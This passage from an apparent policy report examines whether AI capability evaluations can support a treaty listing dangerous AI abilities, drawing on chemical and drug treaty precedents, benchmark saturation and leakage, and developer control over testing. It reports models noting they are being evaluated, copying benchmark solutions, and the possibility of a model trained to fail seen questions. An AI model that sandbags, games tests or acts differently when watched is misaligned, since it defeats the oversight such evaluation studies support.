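Two of the five laboratories put the model over the 50% threshold. If results follow a bell curve around 42% with a standard deviation of 16 points, about 31% of laboratories would put it over. Two laboratories picked at random would disagree about 43% of the time, so the choice of laboratory could easily decide whether the treaty applied.

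The average across all five laboratories is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, counting each laboratory as one observation, runs from about 22% to 62%. If every laboratory raised its attempts from 20 to 1,000, the interval would still run from about 27% to 57%, because extra attempts don't reduce the differences between laboratories. Twenty laboratories making 20 attempts each, with the same average and spread, would narrow the interval to between 34% and just under 50%, using 400 attempts in total instead of 5,000.

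The estimate of 12 points is uncertain. Five laboratories with no real differences between them would produce a spread this wide about 8% of the time, so the developer could argue that the whole disagreement was due to chance, and nobody could disprove this from these numbers.

When good laboratories measure the same chemical, their average is normally the best estimate of the true value, but an average may understate what an AI model can do. The laboratory that got 60% may have drawn out more of the model's ability than the others did, in which case its result is better evidence than the average. But always taking the highest result would be unfair to developers. If all five laboratories had the same true rate of 42%, the highest of their five results would still average about 55% by chance. The next step is for the other four to run the top laboratory's exact setup, much as the three institutes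 exchanged code in the pilot. If they also get about 60%, the setup explains the difference.

### How chemical data cross borders

Governments solved a version of this problem for chemicals decades ago. Since 1981, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, has built a system under which a company that wants to sell a pesticide in 30 countries does not normally have to repeat its rat studies for each one.

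In chemical testing, reproducibility starts with test guidelines, which specify how to carry out a particular kind of study, including how many animals or cell cultures to use, at what doses and for how long. Before the OECD adopts a new method, several laboratories usually try it on coded samples of chemicals whose hazards are known, to check whether their results match one another and the known hazards. Many guidelines also list proficiency chemicals, which a laboratory new to the method has to classify correctly before it tests anything else.

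Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory conducts and records a study. The United States introduced such rules in the 1970s, after investigators found fraudulent safety studies at a large commercial testing company, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories. The OECD's version requires a plan written before the study begins, a single director responsible for the study, quality assurance staff who do not work on the study, and an archive of the raw data. National inspectors visit the laboratories and audit finished studies.

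Under the last part, Mutual Acceptance of Data, a government must accept a safety study from another participating country if the laboratory followed the guideline and Good Laboratory Practice. Several countries outside the OECD have joined, including India, Brazil and South Africa, though China has long stayed out. Governments can still draw different conclusions from the data they accept, so the system would not have ended the argument over brominated dioxins.

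The OECD does not ask a second laboratory to repeat every study. Laboratories establish once that a method is reproducible, and after that inspectors check that people follow it.

Much of this could work for AI. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the NAAIMES network of institutes, makes a modest start on guidelines. Open models with agreed scores could serve as proficiency chemicals, and a laboratory that could not reproduce those scores should not test an unreleased model. CAISI's check on DeepSeek's model used much the same idea. Inspectors could audit test plans and run logs as they audit rat studies. They would catch unreported failures and scoring rules that changed halfway through. They would probably not have caught METR's mistake, because Good Laboratory Practice mainly governs how people conduct a study, not whether the statistics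 are right.

With AI models, another laboratory may be unable to test the same sample. A molecule is the same in every country, other laboratories can buy or make it, and the OECD's rules require a laboratory to keep some of each batch it tests, except in short studies. None of this is true of an AI model behind a company's online service. The company can alter the model without changing its name, and an outside laboratory has no sure way to tell. The company can also withdraw it. While Anthropic had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off in June 2026, no outside laboratory could have repeated a test on either through the public service. The pilot, the hacking strand of the third exercise and CAISI's check all used models with downloadable weights, so the best evidence that laboratories can agree comes from models that nobody can withdraw. The models that states would most want to designate often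 do not have downloadable weights.

A treaty could require the developer to deposit a sealed copy of the weights, with a digital fingerprint to show that nobody had changed them. The deposit would also have to include the software that runs the model, the model's standing instructions and any filters, because the same weights can behave differently on different servers. Even for open models, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists finding a hosting company with "stable, correct inference" among the steps of an evaluation.

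Losing the tested model matters most for a designation. A developer might change its model after a bad result and say that the tested version no longer exists. If a copy was deposited, other laboratories can still check the old result, but only a new test can show whether the altered model still belongs under the treaty.

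## What is a result worth once the benchmark is solved or found faulty?

A laboratory with the right model, harness and settings can still reproduce a misleading score if the test is faulty. The best models may have reached the top of the scale (saturation), the questions may have leaked into training data, or the questions and grading may contain errors. Nobody is proposing a treaty on mathematics or programming, but the best-documented examples come from those fields, where many people check the scores.

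### Running out of scale

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist days. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) gave 6.3% that month, which would be three problems out of 48. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI.

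The corrected version has 41 private problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of them. A better model could solve only one more. Astra still had much room to improve at mathematics, though, since it officially solved only 3% of the open problems in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If models cluster at a low score, the benchmark has only stagnated and may become useful again when better models arrive. The paper rates 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. It also notes that saturation can mean models have mastered the task, provided the test was valid.

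A saturated test can still be good evidence for a capability-class listing. If the parties want to know whether any AI system can do something, a score of 98% on a sound test shows that one can, even if researchers have lost interest in the benchmark.

A solved benchmark may not be enough to sort models into tiers. Suppose a schedule required licences for models that can break into weakly defended networks and banned the release of models that can break into well-defended ones. If every leading model scored close to 100% on a test built from weakly defended networks, evaluators could put them all in the first tier but would have no grounds for putting any in the second. They also couldn't rank the models or tell how far each one exceeded the first tier's threshold.

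METR's time horizons have this problem. Its suite has about 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the latest models failed relatively few of them. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, METR posted a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite could support a designation under a treaty with an 8-hour threshold, but if the threshold were 40 hours, it couldn't reliably show whether a strong model exceeded it.

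### Biology and hacking

Written tests of hazardous biology knowledge were close to saturated by mid-2025. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful for making a weapon. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that models from three companies scored within 1.4 percentage points of one another on WMDP's biology questions: 87.7% for o4-mini, 87.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 86.3% for DeepSeek-R1, against an expert baseline of 60.5%. On the chemistry questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4%, against an expert baseline of 43.3%.

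Tests of laboratory procedure left models more room to improve. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model scored 84% on WMDP's biology questions but only 23% on BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. But DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched people on ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting test, scoring 76.9% to their 79.0%. That is a gap of about two questions out of 108. Newer models probably have less room to improve on these tests.

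A treaty threshold at expert level on WMDP would have covered every model in the 2025 comparison. Yet when Hong and colleagues gave beginners access to models of roughly that generation, the beginners were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks, so the threshold would have been a poor guide to who could make a virus. Some tests may hardly measure biological skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models can solve some benchmarks based on genetic sequences by using simple statistics, such as sequence length.

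Models have saturated hacking benchmarks too. By April 2026, nine months after government institutes used Cybench in their joint exercise, Claude Mythos Preview could solve all 35 of the Cybench challenges Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. In the model's system card, Anthropic calls the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" and reports that the model had saturated nearly all of the company's tests of this type.

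Saturated tests confused the public argument about how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Sceptics said that it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of them were relying on results from an early version of the model, and that many of the benchmarks in the comparison were nearly saturated. Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between the models in the ability to turn a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index, which put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). A delegate could still dispute this ranking, because the intervals overlap and many of the underlying scores came from the developers.

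Finding weaknesses in source code is a separate skill, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for it. It looked at how many serious vulnerabilities organisations reported, which rose sharply after the model's release. But companies were also spending much more on finding vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of that spending from the effect of the model.

When formal tests no longer give useful results, a developer may have little to rely on except its own judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its research staff, mainly because employees had used it extensively and it did not seem close to doing so. Anthropic admits in the system card that it is "inherently difficult" to make the basis for this judgement "legible". The judgement may well be right, but a state that distrusts Anthropic has no way to check it.

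### Leaked answers and broken questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence of leakage and bad grading.

To look for leakage, OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for details of the tasks. All three reproduced parts of some problem descriptions or human-written fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that setting from later versions of the software.

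OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some tests required details, such as a particular function name, that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. Three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI audited, which makes about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

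Leakage mostly weakens the proposer's case, because an opponent can argue that the model remembered the answers and would fail on a new problem. Overly strict grading mostly weakens a claim for an exemption, because the model may have the ability despite its low score. Leakage raises scores and strict grading lowers them, by amounts that differ between models, so no fixed adjustment can correct an old score.

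OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the best score on this newer benchmark also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. After a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them, partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

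Errors were even more common in FrontierMath, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the revised version, which followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. If the errors had made it impossible to get credit for any of those 19, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4.

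The rise from about 5% to 97.6% therefore comes partly from a change in the test, but most of it can't. Counting o4-mini's three solutions against only the sound problems would raise its 2025 score to only about 10%.

### Wording, limit tests and versions

A treaty could avoid some of this trouble by naming the ability in its schedule and leaving out the benchmarks. Some company policies do name benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework from xAI that relies on several, including WMDP and BioLP-bench. If a schedule named those tests, they would stay in force after being solved or found faulty, until the conference of the parties voted to change them.

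An entry that describes only the ability is vaguer. Karnofsky complains that phrases in company policies such as "meaningfully improved assistance" leave a lot of room for interpretation. His own version for biological weapons is specific enough for evaluators to design a test from it. It describes an AI system that could advise an actor with a college education, moderate time and money, and no deep expertise as effectively as a human expert could.

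The parties could then keep a separate list of accepted tests, much like the Stockholm Convention's guidance list for PFOA. Xiao's complaint about such lists would apply to this list too, so the treaty should state whether passing a listed test is conclusive or only evidence.

Karnofsky's limit evals, the hardest tests anyone could run, address saturation more directly. For hacking, he suggests giving an AI system to the sort of specialists a moderately resourced state employs, who would attack consenting organisations and try to match what the best intelligence services have done. He concedes that a model might pass without raising real-world risk. But no practical test would remain to check this, so he thinks decision-makers should assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

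FrontierMath Tier 4 was extremely hard, but it wasn't a limit test, because a full score on it corresponds to no particular danger. A limit test is derived from the ability listed in the schedule, so when a model reaches the top, the parties have learned what they needed to know, though they still can't rank the models that pass. Limit tests are also slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues' less ambitious trial took eight weeks and left its main question open. The parties might manage such a test once for a capability-class listing, but are unlikely to manage one for each new model. They would probably also want someone other than Karnofsky to design it, since he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

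Easier tests will still be necessary, and they need version numbers and a plan for replacing them. Epoch AI's record of changes is a reasonable example to follow. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that in January 2026 Epoch AI found a grading error in one problem and a faulty statement in another. It regraded the old answers to the first problem. For the second, it corrected the statement and reran every model that had scored above 10%. A treaty body could rerun old models only if it still had them, which is another reason for developers to deposit them.

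Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to decide at the outset when they will revise or retire a test. Their own measure shows why the rule needs careful drafting. If *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ the fifth best and SE the standard error of the difference between them, the saturation index is

S = exp(−[(*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE]²).

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 91%. To reduce the influence of test size, the index calculates the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, in this case 20. The result is 0.78, suggesting the test should be retired. Using all 400 questions gives 0.007, suggesting it still separates the top models. The choice hardly changes how the 60 benchmarks rank by saturation, but only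 18% of them stay in the same category. Unless the treaty specified the formula, a developer could choose whichever one discredited a test with inconvenient results.

Evaluators should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, so that the parties can compare results across the change. They should also audit the replacement before relying on it. SWE-Bench Pro took its tasks from software projects in much the same way as its predecessor and inherited many of the same faults. Anthropic found a subtler weakness in a new test of attacks on the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, starting from 50 categories of crash, but almost all its successes exploited the same two bugs. The model still outperformed its predecessors on a variant Anthropic built without those bugs.

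### Keeping questions secret

Keeping a test secret protects it from leakage, and in biology can also keep hazardous information out of circulation, but it doesn't seem to prevent saturation. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although their sample included only four private ones.

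Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Anyone can check OpenAI's examples of faulty SWE-bench tasks because the tasks are public. With FrontierMath, outsiders had to wait for Epoch AI to review its own problems. A state about to vote on a listing has good reason to read the questions first, but its experts might then pass them to a developer in their own country.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, along with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20 as a check. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), so there was no sign that OpenAI's access had raised the score. Under a treaty, the same pattern could be suspicious, because a developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail the questions the developer had seen, and the model would then do better on the rest.

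A treaty could divide its question bank in a similar way. Experts from the parties would read one half under confidentiality rules, as OPCW member states did with the formula of the Salisbury nerve agent. A separate body would keep the other half sealed until the test, and a large difference between the two scores would prompt an investigation. The bank would need to be big, because small gaps would be easy to dismiss as chance. By Fisher's exact test, even the gap between 18% and 50% would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two sets were equally hard. Larger tests also tend to saturate less, according to Akhtar and colleagues.

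Evaluators can write hundreds of questions, but they can't easily build hundreds of simulated company networks. After the runs on a simulated network, the parties' experts could inspect its design and the full logs. The evaluators would then retire that network and build another for the next model.

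## Can evaluation evidence outlast a treaty's timetable?

A fresh test doesn't help much if its result is out of date by the time states act on it. The leading AI model can change within weeks, while existing treaties take anywhere from six months to more than ten years to move from formal review to a listing, and some states then take years more to apply the listing.

### Five years for a pesticide

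In 2021, the European Union proposed listing chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that farmers have used since the 1960s, under the Stockholm Convention. The review committee agreed in January 2022 that it passed the screening. That September, the committee put off a decision on the risk profile because some members were unsure how severe the harm was, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. It adopted the profile in October 2023 and recommended a listing in September 2024. The conference of the parties listed chlorpyrifos at its meeting in April and May 2025, about 40 months after the screening.

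The year's delay over the risk profile probably did not affect that date. Two groups of industrial chemicals passed the screening at the same meeting as chlorpyrifos, and the committee adopted their risk profiles a year before that of chlorpyrifos. They still had to wait for the 2025 conference, because the committee had not finished reviewing any of the three when the previous conference met in May 2023. When a conference meets every two years, a quicker scientific review may not lead to an earlier vote.

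By September 2024, 42 countries had banned chlorpyrifos, and much of the remaining argument was about exemptions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024) reports that an observer from China told the committee the alternatives were three to four times as expensive and less effective. The committee recommended exemptions for pests on four crops, along with some uses against locusts, cattle ticks and wood pests. The conference increased the number of crops to eighteen. The delay did not weaken the scientific evidence, because chlorpyrifos was as toxic in 2025 as it had been in 2022, and toxicologists had had three more years to study it.

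The United Nations' official notice of the listing, *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), is dated 16 December 2025, seven months after the conference vote. It gave each party a year to refuse the change, so the listing takes effect on 16 December 2026, nearly five years after the screening. The mercury treaty has the same waiting period, and amendments announced on 23 March 2026 take effect on 23 March 2027 (Minamata Convention, 2026).

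Even then, a listing does not bind everyone. Argentina, Australia and several other countries have declared that no Stockholm listing applies to them until they ratify it. The May 2023 listings took effect for most parties in February 2025 (United Nations, 2025), but not until 28 July 2026 for South Korea (United Nations, 2026). Parties that support a listing can be late too. The EU opted out of the 2013 listing of the flame retardant HBCD because its own legislation wasn't ready. It said it would accept the listing by August 2015 but did so only in April 2016, according to the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*.

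Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which manufacturers use in metalworking fluids and plastics, took much longer. The committee agreed to draft a risk profile in 2006 and recommended a listing in 2016. The review was slow partly because industry used these chemicals so widely, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025). The conference listed them in 2017, and China, the largest producer, ratified the change in March 2023.

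Some delays have little to do with evidence. Under the Rotterdam Convention, exporters of listed chemicals need the importing country's consent. Its parties agreed in 2006 that chrysotile asbestos met the criteria, but six still opposed listing it in 2025. Once the parties agree, listings take effect quickly. The Rotterdam Convention's *Listing of carbosulfan and fenthion formulations in Annex III* records that two pesticide listings from the spring 2025 meetings took effect on 22 October. By then, the UN had not yet sent out its notice about chlorpyrifos.

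Parties to the chemical weapons treaty moved faster after the Salisbury attack. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018, and the OPCW's Director-General issued an evaluation of it on 14 December, according to the decision text published by the Government of Canada (2021). The conference adopted the change in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020. The expert evaluation took about two of the almost 20 months between the proposal and the change taking effect.

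Drug control can be even faster. WHO's expert committee reviewed isotonitazene in October 2020, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs scheduled it in April 2021. Under the 1961 convention, such a decision binds each party as soon as that party receives notice of it.

| Item | Formal review to decision | Decision to general effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorpyrifos | 40 months | 19 months |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | About 10½ years | 19 months |
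| Novichok agents | 13 months | 6 months |
| Isotonitazene | 6 months | On receipt of the notice |

The comparison is rough because the starting points differ. Chlorpyrifos is timed from its screening, the paraffins from the decision to draft a risk profile, Novichoks from the proposal, and isotonitazene from the expert review.

### Ten doublings before a vote

The usual measure of the speed of AI progress is how long METR's time horizon takes to double. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and at 196 days (about six and a half months) for the full series since 2019. Its March correction lowered the newest horizons, which would lengthen the 89-day figure somewhat. AISI estimated 4.2 months in May, using horizons at 80% reliability, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in June. An older estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

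Leading models also lose first place quickly. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, the median time in first place has been about seven weeks. At that pace, about 25 models would lead in turn over forty months. The true number would probably be lower, since a few models have led for much longer than the median.

Models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by about four months, though the gap depends on how it is measured. CAISI put leading Chinese models, many of them downloadable, about eight months behind American ones. A model that catches up on general benchmarks can still lack a particular dangerous skill.

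These figures can be set against the time it took to list chlorpyrifos. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

With *T* = 40 and *d* = 4, the horizon doubles ten times and grows 1,024-fold. With *d* = 7, it doubles 5.7 times and grows about 50-fold. If the best model at the screening could handle one-hour tasks, the best model at the vote would handle tasks of about 50 hours on the slower trend and about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, on the faster one.

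This calculation illustrates the mismatch but would make a poor forecast. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the answer greatly, and METR's 89-day doubling time would give a factor of about 13,000. The trend comes from a few years of data on software tasks and could slow or speed up. Nobody can yet check the upper part of the range, since METR's tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. A horizon 50 times as long also doesn't make a model 50 times as dangerous. But even on the slower trend, a ranking of models made at the screening would be useless by the time of the vote.

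### Which findings expire

Suppose a state had proposed listing autonomous network intrusion in April 2026 because Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in The Last Ones. By December, when newer models solved the harder Zero Energy simulation, the April result no longer reliably showed which model was best or how often the best model would succeed. But it still showed that an AI system could carry out this kind of attack on a weakly defended network, and the later tests strengthened that conclusion.

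| Finding | Does it last? |
|---|---|
| Some AI system can do this in a sound test | Yes, unless someone finds a fault in the test |
| This version of a model can do it | Yes, for that version, which its developer may since have changed or withdrawn |
| This model can't do it | No: better tools or a larger budget may bring the ability out |
| No existing model can do it | No: the next release may |
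| This model is the strongest | Often for only a few weeks |
| A successful attack costs $200 | No: prices fall and methods improve |
| Only three companies have this ability | No: others catch up, some with downloadable models |

A finding that a model lacks an ability can become outdated even if nobody changes the model, because users build better harnesses for it. Proof that a model has an ability lasts longer, but it can become less relevant. For example, a simulated network contains weaknesses that were common when evaluators built it. If organisations fix those weaknesses over the next three years, the model's success in the simulation will be weaker evidence that it could attack real networks. The proposer would then have to update the evidence about defenders, but could still use the original proof that the model carried out the simulated attack.

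Long procedures weaken evidence about named models the most. An exemption depends on a finding that a model can't do something, and findings of that kind are the most likely to become false. A designation depends on a finding that a model can do something. That stays true of the tested version, but the developer may have replaced that version before the conference meets. A capability-class listing depends mainly on proof that some system has the capability, and a slow review gives other laboratories time to confirm it.

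The control itself may still come too late. If downloadable models trail the strongest models by four months, then by the end of a 40-month review, anyone could probably have downloaded a model with the ability for about three years, and no treaty can recall those copies. Even the six months isotonitazene took from review to vote would have been too slow. A listing could still restrict companies that sell access to stronger models, but the parties would need to know how much of the danger anyone could still control, and evidence about availability is among the first to become outdated.

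Opt-outs matter more for AI than for chemicals. Six parties, including the EU and Britain, declined to accept the 2023 listing of the plastics additive UV-328 before it took effect. Continued use of such an additive in one country adds some pollution, while a country that refuses to apply an AI listing could host a model for users everywhere.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may control the wrong thing, while those that wait for firm proof may act after the harm is done. A treaty can ease this dilemma if early decisions are easy to reverse.

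Drug law does this through provisional control. Once a party or WHO has notified the UN about a new substance, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can require all parties to the 1961 convention to treat it as a Schedule I drug until the commission makes its final decision. Under the weaker 1971 convention, if the notification suggests that the substance belongs in one of the two strictest schedules, parties only have to consider applying controls provisionally.

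Provisional control lets states act on weaker evidence while they collect better evidence. If a model had passed a serious hacking test in one laboratory, for example, the parties could restrict it while other laboratories repeated the test, and the developer would have a reason to help them finish quickly. The restriction would have to leave evaluators with access, unlike the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

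The control would also need an end date. Under the 1961 convention, it can last until the commission decides, with no time limit. American drug law limits temporary control of a substance to two years, with one extension of up to a year. An AI treaty could limit the control to a few months and name in advance the tests that would settle the question. Otherwise, a state could use one disputed result to keep a rival's product off the market.

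### Keeping the file fresh

A simpler remedy is for evaluators to rerun the agreed protocol on the newest models shortly before the vote and add the results to the file. This would be fairly easy for hacking but much harder for biology, because a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes weeks of laboratory work.

New results can cause procedural trouble. In the debate over brominated dioxins, the chair excluded studies that arrived late. An AI treaty could avoid this by setting the retest protocol when the committee adopts its recommendation and circulating the results, say, 60 days before the conference. The parties would then have new results from a method they had already examined. If the newest models also succeeded, the proposal would be stronger. If they failed, the parties would have to find out why, but the original success would still stand.

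Expiry dates would stop delegates from citing old results as if they were current. The Stockholm Convention already limits exemptions this way. They lapse five years after a listing takes effect unless the party chose an earlier date or obtains an extension, according to the convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions*. In 2025 the conference reopened the UV-328 listing to add an exemption for certain aircraft parts, which must end by the close of 2030, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) notice of 9 October. Ending exemptions by default is useful because it puts the burden on whoever wants to keep them.

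Five years would be far too long for AI, since it holds 15 four-month doublings. The parties could derive a shorter limit from the distance between current models and the treaty's threshold. If the best measured horizon is *h* and the threshold is *H*, the trend reaches the threshold after

*t* = *d* log₂(*H*/*h*).

If the best model can complete two-hour tasks and the threshold is 16 hours, task length must double three times to reach it. That would take 12 months if it doubles every four months, or 21 months if it doubles every seven. A finding that no model has reached the threshold should therefore expire well within a year. The formula is too strict for an exemption that covers one unchanged model, because the trend measures progress across new models. For that model, the parties would need to estimate how far better tools and larger budgets might raise its score.

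Expiry dates would also give opponents a new way to block a listing. If every result expired after 12 months, the evidence would expire three times during a 40-month review, and a state opposed to the listing could block it just by repeatedly asking for more time. Two rules would limit this. Successes in sound tests would not expire, though opponents could still challenge them. When any other result expired, evaluators would repeat the test while the proposal kept its place in the queue.

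### Deciding some things in advance

A treaty entry could also name a trigger, such as covering any model that takes control of a specified kind of test network in at least two of twelve runs, for less than $1,000 per success. The parties would settle the argument about harm and agree on the standard before they knew which country's model would meet it first.

If a trigger relies on a test that is faulty or that models saturate, the treaty may cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones, and there is no vote at which someone could notice. Negotiators also can't write a trigger for an ability nobody has thought of. A sensible compromise would be for a test result to start provisional control immediately and open a short period for challenges. This would go further than the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, in which a crossed threshold would only lead states to meet.

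Most named models would still need an individual decision. If the parties delegated these decisions to a technical body, that body could use results only days old. The OPCW's evaluation of the Novichok proposal took 59 days, which is a reasonable guide to how quickly technical staff can work. A leading model could lose first place on Epoch AI's index in that time, but it would often still have millions of users, so designating it would matter.

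Delegation doesn't guarantee speed. The EU lets the European Commission update its list of banned pollutants without passing a new law. Chlorpyrifos should have been easy to add, because the EU had already stopped approving it for use in pesticides. But the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 30.6.2026* (2026) came almost 14 months after the conference's vote, after the Commission had consulted national experts and industry, and then the public for four weeks. An AI treaty would have to set deadlines for the technical body and specify what happens if it misses them.

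States would probably insist on a right of appeal. A designation could stay in force until the next conference, which could overturn it. That conference might be two years away, so the technical body would have to keep the run logs and the deposited copy of the model until the appeal was over.

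## What follows from developers controlling the tests?

A technical body could designate a model within weeks only if it could test the model. Before release, outside evaluators almost always need the developer's consent, and the developer usually decides which version they test, for how long and under what conditions. These choices can change the results even when everyone is honest.

### How a developer can shape a result

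A company that wants a low score can submit a version of its model trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can affect a score. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, and OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' consensus score, as a warning level. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%, and refused to answer, or to answer fully, another 16. To be cautious, OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scores, which would have given Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. A company that counted refusals as failures could have reported 63%, well below the warning level.

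The choice of version tested can also make a product look more capable than it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports scores for writing attacks on recent browser flaws that Astra achieved with special access for security work, which ordinary customers don't have.

Short testing periods usually lower capability scores because evaluators can try fewer ways of drawing out the ability. SecureBio's four business days with Astra were not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The system card and SecureBio's disclosure show what access three outside evaluators had and what they could not do.

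| Evaluator | Access to Astra | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Several pre-release versions, including one that does not refuse biology requests, with classifiers off for capability tests | Carry out its full assessment |
| Apollo Research | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two | Compare its reasoning with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not shown it |
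| AISI | A pre-release version with cyber classifiers off | Finish testing how Astra might evade monitoring during long tasks |

Safeguards also lower the score. A test with safeguards on measures the product customers use, which is useful for a release decision but gives little evidence of what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

If evaluators can't see a model's reasoning, a low score may look more trustworthy than it is. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Without access to the reasoning, it would have had much less cause to doubt those rates. Hidden reasoning can also conceal cheating that raised a score.

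Funding tends to bias results towards what the payer wants, though the influence may be indirect. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing encourages a "cordial relationship" with them. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access to the next model.

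A developer that chooses which results to publish can bias the evidence in either direction, even if every test is sound. In the earlier invented example, laboratories' results followed a bell curve around 42% with a standard deviation of 16 points. A developer that commissioned five such tests and published only the lowest result would report about 23% on average, while one that wanted a listing could publish only the highest, which would average about 61%.

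### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The developer may also decide which score counts as dangerous. OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

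On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached it.

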